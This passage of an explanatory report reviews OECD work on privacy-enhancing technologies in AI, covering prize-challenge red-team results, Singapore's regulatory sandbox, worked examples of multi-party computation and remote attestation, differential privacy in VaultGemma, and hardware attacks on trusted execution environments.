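1. The network calculated two possible updates to the model, one for a normal account and one for a flagged account.
2. The bank entered the true flag into a secure multi-party computation.
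3. The protocol selected the matching update without showing the network which one it was.
4. A third party added noise, so that nobody could work backwards from the model to the flag.

Scarlet Pets, the Rutgers University team that won first prize for the US payments task, reported accuracy comparable to that of centralised training. The red teams' findings were much less encouraging. The winning US red team, from ETH Zurich, targeted the banks' flags and reported attacks with near-perfect accuracy in its summary in NIST's *US-UK PETs Prize Challenge*. On the pandemic task, it found that the systems had little practical value and did no better than models that each data holder could train alone, which would also give more privacy.

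Two of its members, Dekoninck and Dimitrov, wrote in *The Role of Red Teaming in PETs* (2023) that they had "managed to significantly compromise all the systems we evaluated". They had an incentive to find faults, since they won $60,000 for doing so, and a non-disclosure agreement kept them from publishing details. They also had full access to the code, and some of the faults they counted concerned usefulness rather than leaks. Even so, their account is hard to reconcile with the UK government's announcement, *At Summit for Democracy, the United Kingdom and the United States Announce*, in which officials said that the winning systems let models learn "without exposing any sensitive data".

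Many of the faults came from how teams had combined the techniques. Dekoninck and Dimitrov were surprised by how many teams had misunderstood the task's requirements or how the parties would interact. The runner-up among the US red teams, a lone researcher, called the underlying techniques "rock-solid" and looked for small mistakes in the code. The contests support the OECD's warning that techniques can leak when developers implement them carelessly, and suggest that even specialists find this hard to avoid.

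The public trials are weaker evidence about routine use. Teams did not have to reconcile real banks' records, agree on who was liable for a leak or keep a system running for years. The UK's privacy regulator advised British participants, but a prize did not amount to legal approval. UKRI's *Privacy Enhancing Technologies (PETs) Prize Challenges winners* lists an award for showing compliance with the relevant regulations. A panel of assessors gave it to the company Diagonal Works for "meaningful consideration of the regulatory implications" of its design.

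### Singapore's sandbox and the pandemic demonstration

A regulatory sandbox is closer to ordinary business, because companies bring their own problems. France's regulator opened one in 2021 and helped the University Hospital of Lille use federated learning in clinical studies. Singapore's sandbox, which opened on 20 July 2022, is specifically for PETs. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) runs it with the country's privacy regulator. They help companies choose a technique for sharing data and find out its technical limits. They planned from the start to turn the pilots into case studies and guidance.

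Participants have included TikTok, the payments company Ant International and the publisher SPH Media, according to DPEX Network's *New DPTM Standards, AI Assurance Testing, Spotlighting PETs at PDP Week 2025* (2025). They used federated learning, secure multi-party computation, trusted execution environments or differential privacy to analyse data with other organisations. The Japanese builder Kajima used synthetic data to simulate how people behave in buildings. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank, also lists case studies on health care, fraud detection at Mastercard and advertising at Meta.

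In July 2025 Singapore published an adoption guide drawn from these projects. It includes a tool for matching a business problem to a technique and a checklist for deploying the technique. The guide partly addresses the adopters' problem, since a company can start from what earlier participants learned. IMDA's chief executive described PETs as increasingly mainstream.

The sandbox shows that large companies will try PETs on commercial problems when a regulator is involved. It is harder to tell how well the projects worked, because DPEX Network's account gives no figures for accuracy, cost or leakage, or for the number of pilots that became permanent services. The companies also chose to take part and had official help, so their experience may not apply to a small firm acting alone.

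Singapore also hosted a demonstration for the Global Partnership on AI, whose working group on data governance wanted to test PETs on a problem whose solution would benefit the public. A scoping study with the consultancy Capgemini, completed in July 2022, recommended sharing data to make societies more resilient to pandemics. IMDA then became the partner, and Singapore's Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, delivered the project. *Overcoming Data Barriers via Trustworthy Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) records that the team completed the demonstration and wrote up its lessons. The paper notes that the views in it are not necessarily those of the OECD.

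The project is evidence that an international group, a government agency and a university could take one such use case from proposal to demonstration. The demonstration is still some way from a service that health authorities could rely on during an outbreak. They would need prior agreements on who may use the data and for what, which a single demonstration cannot provide.

### What became of the US measures

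By the time Singapore was expanding its programme in 2025, the United States had dropped part of its own. The OECD's May 2024 workshop note had cited three American measures supporting PETs: a 2023 national strategy, a research bill and President Biden's executive order on AI.

The strategy set goals for research into analysing sensitive data without direct access to the data, but it created no legal duties for companies. The bill would have required federal agencies, in particular the National Science Foundation, to support PET research. The House of Representatives passed it on 29 April 2024, but the Senate did not pass it before that Congress ended in January 2025, so it lapsed.

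The executive order, issued in October 2023, called for stronger privacy-preserving research. In February 2024, FPF announced grants from the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy to advance the order, which supported a network of PET researchers. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but NIST still completed the guidelines for evaluating differential privacy that the order had required, publishing the final version two months after the revocation.

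## The 2025 report on training and sharing AI models

The OECD has held at least three workshops on PETs and AI. It wrote the note citing those American measures for the first, in London on 13 May 2024. The United Kingdom and Estonia hosted that workshop under a technology partnership between the two countries, according to *Data protection in a borderless digital landscape* (2024), a blog post by the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. Singapore hosted the second, an invitation-only afternoon on 16 July, which is listed in its privacy regulator's programme, PDPC's *Personal Data Protection Week 2024* (2024). The OECD planned to turn the discussions into a paper by the end of 2024. It published the paper, *Sharing trustworthy AI models with privacy-enhancing technologies* (2025), on 17 June 2025, the day after a third workshop.

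### From techniques to uses

Reimsbach-Kounatze and Reynolds organised their 2023 report by technique, but the OECD organised the London discussion by use, such as detecting fraud across several banks or analysing health records on a rented cloud server. It reasoned that many PETs suit only specific uses, which potential adopters often don't know about, and that starting from the use avoids favouring any one technique.

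The choice of speakers somewhat undermined that neutrality. Five of the six people who presented case studies came from companies, most of which sell PETs, and the sixth came from Israel's health ministry. Vendors know their successes well but have little reason to describe failed projects. Participants were allowed to repeat what they heard but not to identify who said it, so outsiders cannot easily judge the claims.

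One session was about measuring effectiveness in ways that regulators would find more useful than ε. Because ε measures only differential privacy, a regulator cannot use it to compare a differentially private model with one that a company runs on protected hardware. The organisers wanted benchmarks that would work across techniques and also help companies estimate the financial return. *Benchmarking the effectiveness of PETs across use cases* (Kung, 2024) mapped international standards, from a 2011 privacy framework to later ones on impact assessment and privacy engineering. Such standards give organisations a shared vocabulary and procedure, but a hospital could follow them all and still not know how much its model leaks. A year later, the abstract of the OECD's report did not mention a common benchmark.

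### Two types of use

The report's abstract divides the uses of PETs in AI into two types. The first is improving a model's performance through "confidential and minimal use of input data", for which it lists trusted execution environments, federated learning and secure multi-party computation. The second is creating or sharing a model confidentially, for which it lists differential privacy, trusted execution environments and homomorphic encryption.

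The three hospitals would need both. While they train their lung model together, they want to hide their scans from each other. When they offer the finished model to a fourth hospital, they must also consider what its parameters reveal and whether that hospital could copy it. The abstract accordingly lists intellectual property among the things PETs protect.

The May 2024 note goes into more detail about individual techniques. The OECD wrote it as the foundation for the report but called it preliminary, so its cases and its table of AI stages represent the OECD's thinking a year before publication. The table marks where each technique can help:

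| Stage | Techniques marked in the 2024 note |
|---|---|
| Building: collecting data | Differential privacy |
| Building: stored data | Synthetic data, homomorphic and other encryption |
| Building: input | Synthetic data, homomorphic and other encryption, differential privacy, federated learning, multi-party computation |
| Building: analysis | Trusted execution environments, federated learning, multi-party computation |
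| Building: the model | Homomorphic and other encryption |
| Building: output | Differential privacy, multi-party computation |
| Using: input | Homomorphic and other encryption, differential privacy |
| Using: the model | Homomorphic and other encryption, differential privacy, trusted execution environments |
| Using: output | Homomorphic and other encryption, differential privacy, multi-party computation |

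The OECD called this overview "tentative", and some of the missing marks are hard to explain. Trusted execution environments have no mark for input at either phase, although the note's text describes them as protecting data. Differential privacy has no mark for analysis during building, although Apple's phones add noise at that point.

Most of the documented uses are in the building phase, including Apple's training of Siri and the insurer Provinzial's work with synthetic records from the company Statice. Neither description includes a figure for accuracy or leakage. For more cases, the note refers readers to the *Repository of Privacy Enhancing Technologies (PETs) Use Cases* from the UK's technology department, DSIT. DSIT warns there that it has not accessed the systems and does not endorse them.

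### Multi-party computation: splitting a number into shares

In the note's third case, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre wants to know how often hackers attack Dutch organisations, but the victims would rather not publicise a breach, to protect their reputations. The company Roseman Labs supplies a system based on secure multi-party computation that lets the centre see trends without seeing which organisation reported what.

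A small example shows how this can work. Suppose that three companies suffered 4, 7 and 1 attacks, and that three separate operators each run a server. All the arithmetic keeps only the last two digits, so 112 becomes 12. Each company picks two random numbers between 0 and 99, then chooses a third so that all three add up to its secret. It sends one of these shares to each server:

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum, last two digits |
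|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 61 | 88 | 55 | 4 |
| Company B | 20 | 35 | 52 | 7 |
| Company C | 93 | 14 | 94 | 1 |
| Total | 74 | 37 | 1 | 12 |

Each server adds up its own column and publishes only the total. The three totals add up to 112, which is 12 modulo 100, the true number of attacks. Server 1's share of 61 reveals nothing about company A's number, because that share is equally likely whatever the number is. Combining the shares from servers 1 and 2 also reveals nothing, since each possible third share would give a different answer. In this kind of protocol, the random numbers provide all the protection, although the OECD describes them as something that can be added to mask the inputs further.

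Multiplication takes more work, and a neural network needs a great deal of it. To multiply two shared secrets a and b, the servers need two random numbers, u and v, and their product w, which someone has prepared and split into shares beforehand. They publish d = a − u and e = b − v, which reveal nothing because u and v are random. They can then compute shares of the product from

ab = de + dv + eu + w

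Since d and e are now public, each server can compute its part of dv + eu + w from its own shares, and one server adds de. But the servers had to exchange messages to make d and e public. A large model requires billions of multiplications, and even when servers batch many of them together, the traffic makes the method slow.

The protection also depends on the parties not pooling what they hold. If all three servers pool their shares, they can read every company's figure. If companies A and B pool their figures, they can subtract their combined 11 from the published total of 12 and learn that C had one attack, even though the protocol worked correctly. This second risk is small with hundreds of contributors.

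### Trusted execution environments and remote attestation

A trusted execution environment avoids the messages by decrypting the data where the machine's operator is not supposed to have access to it. The UK government's *Cost-benefit awareness tool* describes it as a secure area within a processor, isolated from the main operating system. Because the processor works on decrypted data there, it can run almost any program. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024) sees this flexibility as the main advantage over homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation, which it considers limited to certain mathematical operations.

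A hospital that sends scans to such a machine needs to know that the protected area exists and what program is running in it. Remote attestation provides the evidence, roughly as follows:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the processor, and vouches for the matching public key.
2. The operator loads a program into the protected area. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program, a short string that would change if anyone altered a single character.
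3. The hospital sends a random number, so that the operator cannot reply with an old report.
4. The processor signs a report containing the fingerprint, the random number and a new public key whose private half never leaves the protected area.
5. The hospital checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key, and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it expects.
6. If both are right, the hospital encrypts the scans with the new key and sends them. Only the program in the protected area can decrypt them.

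The fingerprint identifies the program but does not show that it is well written. A program with a fault that leaks scans will still pass attestation, so somebody the hospital trusts has to inspect the code. Takenouchi (2025), in *Building Verifiable Trust in DFFT through PETs*, a presentation to the third OECD workshop, makes the related point that middleware needs checking too, because a flaw there would undermine everything built on it. Middleware is the software that connects an application to the protected hardware, and it often performs the attestation for the client.

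### A hospital and a company's secret model

Suppose a company will not disclose its lung model's parameters and a hospital will not disclose its patients' data. In the simple model that scores size and age, let w₁ be 0.5 and w₂ be 0.1. The patient is 64 and has a 12-millimetre spot.

The two parties rent a cloud server with a trusted execution environment and agree on a short program that computes a score, sends it to the hospital and erases the rest. Each of them checks by remote attestation that the server is running this program. The company then sends its encrypted parameters and the hospital its encrypted measurements. Inside the protected area, the program computes

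(0.5 × 12) + (0.1 × 64) = 12.4

and returns the result. The trusted execution environment has hidden the patient from the company, the model from the hospital, and both from the cloud provider.

It has not limited what the hospital can learn from the answers. If the hospital asks about an imaginary patient of the same age with a 13-millimetre spot, the score is 12.9. The difference, 0.5, is w₁, and the hospital can then work out w₂ from the first score, so two questions reveal the whole model. A real network would take far more questions to copy because it has far more parameters. The company can also make copying harder by rounding the scores or limiting each customer's questions.

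Differential privacy protects a third group, the past patients whose records the company used to train the model. The company has to apply it during training, before this hospital becomes a customer. The hospital could still copy the model's parameters, but they would reveal little about any one of those patients.

Homomorphic encryption can also hide the new patient's data, because the company can run the model on its own server without decrypting the data. The hospital no longer has to trust a chip manufacturer, and the model stays secret because it never leaves the company. The extra computation would hardly matter for two multiplications, but a large language model would still be slow.

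### What differential privacy costs a language model

The OECD acknowledges that balancing usefulness against efficiency is difficult, and a Google model illustrates the difficulty. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained with differential privacy from the start. This training method calculates how each example would change the parameters, shrinks any change above a fixed limit, sums the changes for a large batch and adds noise in proportion to the limit. The limit serves the same purpose as sensitivity in the hospital's monthly count.

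Google reported an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion, which is a small allowance for exceeding the bound that ε sets. Its tests found no detectable memorisation of training text, but it judged the model about as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier. That is a large loss of usefulness for a general chatbot. A developer can reduce this loss by training on public text without differential privacy and applying it only when adding sensitive records, although the public text then lacks that protection.

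VaultGemma also illustrates why the London workshop was dissatisfied with ε. Google's guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person. For one sequence, an ε of 2 limits the ratio between the probabilities to about 7.4. If someone's details appear in ten sequences, the combined ε is 20 and the limit rises to about 485 million, which is no real guarantee. A regulator therefore can't directly compare this model's ε with that of a hospital database where each patient has one record, because the hospital's guarantee covers each patient.

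In a separate paper on choosing PETs for AI, Google argues that a PET often makes a product possible, rather than only making it less useful. Its example is the Google Maps feature that shows how busy a place is. This is a fair point where the alternative is having no data, but it is less persuasive for models that developers can train on public text without any PET.

### Weaknesses in protected hardware

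Trusted execution environments do not require developers to accept a worse model, but their security depends on hardware that researchers have repeatedly broken. In October 2025, a team that included researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack on recent Intel and AMD server processors. They showed that someone with physical access to a server could use inexpensive equipment to observe its memory traffic and recover secret keys, including those used for attestation. An attacker could then produce a valid-looking attestation report for a machine that offers no protection.

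Manufacturers generally do not promise protection against physical attacks of this kind. This exclusion is awkward for the hospital because the technology is meant to shut out the cloud provider, among others, and the provider's staff have physical access. The technology can still protect the hospital against remote intruders and other customers of the same cloud, but the hospital relies partly on locked doors and staff checks for protection against the provider itself.

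The OECD's 2024 table of limitations lists "digital security challenges" for trusted execution environments, and the abstract of its 2025 report recommends combining PETs so that one compensates for another's weaknesses. The attacks support both points. For example, if each operator in a multi-party computation ran its share on protected hardware, an attacker would have to break into several buildings, but the hospital would have to use the slower protocol.

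### Removing a patient from a trained model

Even when the techniques work well, the OECD's doubts about the right to erasure remain. They concern removing information from a model after training, which researchers call machine unlearning. This is difficult because each patient's record slightly changes the model's parameters, and every later change depends on the earlier ones. The hospitals could reliably remove a patient's information by retraining the model without that patient's record, but this would be expensive if requests kept arriving.

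Differential privacy partly helps, because a model trained with a small ε retains little information about any one patient that would need to be removed. This might not satisfy the law, however, because the hospital did use the patient's record.

### Advice to governments, and a request from industry

The report advises governments and regulators to encourage adoption through guidance, regulatory sandboxes and support for research and development, which the OECD hopes will build "sustainable PET markets". The 2024 note gives two further examples of government action. Estonia focused its procurement for Bürokratt, a virtual assistant for public services, on PETs such as federated learning and synthetic data. Japan issued guidelines for certifying "personal data trust banks", which are services that manage people's data. The OECD classes these guidelines as certification of trusted PETs, but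 certifying such a service is different from testing whether a technique leaks data.

One of the cases presented at the workshop on 16 June 2025 was a joint analysis of a mobile operator's location data and an airline's ticket data. The companies match their records with a protocol based on homomorphic encryption, run it in trusted execution environments that check each other, and add noise to the resulting tourism statistics. Japanese law generally does not treat this as processing personal data, according to Takenouchi, but a company that wants to export the system has to check the law in each country, at considerable cost. Takenouchi therefore called for governments to jointly clarify how the law treats PETs.

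Takenouchi has a commercial interest in the answer, as vice president of public affairs at Acompany, which the presentation lists among the vendors of middleware for trusted execution environments. Takenouchi also directs a trade association chaired by Acompany's chief executive, according to slides for a talk in Japan a month later, *PETs(Privacy Enhancing Technologies)とガバナンス* (2025). A ruling that such systems fall outside privacy law would help the firm's sales, as would adding remote attestation to a repository of use cases, which the presentation also recommends. The complaint about legal uncertainty is still credible, because the OECD's survey had found the same problem two years earlier. But governments could also resolve the uncertainty by deciding that the law does apply, and TEE.fail is a reason for them to be cautious about any exemption that depends on attestation.

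### Work on PETs since June 2025

The OECD has continued to recommend PETs, mostly in papers about other subjects. According to CADE's *OECD publishes policy paper on mapping data collection mechanism for AI training*, one paper maps how developers collect data for training AI and cites PETs and synthetic data as safeguards. Another, on access to data, describes PETs as complementing national privacy laws and as increasingly important for sharing data and AI models.

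The OECD's October 2026 paper on neurodata, information about people's brain activity, seems a natural place to discuss PETs. LaCasse, in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*, reports recommendations for common standards and secure ways of sharing data, but mentions no PET by name. The OECD paper draws on a study of 16 companies in six countries. Almost none reported contact with a data protection authority, although they had dealt with medical device regulators. Guidance and sandboxes run by privacy regulators are therefore unlikely to reach such firms.

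Singapore has moved further towards the kind of use in the hospital example. IMDA has listed training and running generative AI models in trusted execution environments as potential projects. In July 2026 it added cases involving Singapore General Hospital and Ant International to its sandbox, and the techniques include trusted execution environments, according to MLex's *Singapore launches new privacy-enhancing technology guides, expands PET Sandbox* (2026). The authorities also published a guide to federated learning and updated their guidance on synthetic data.
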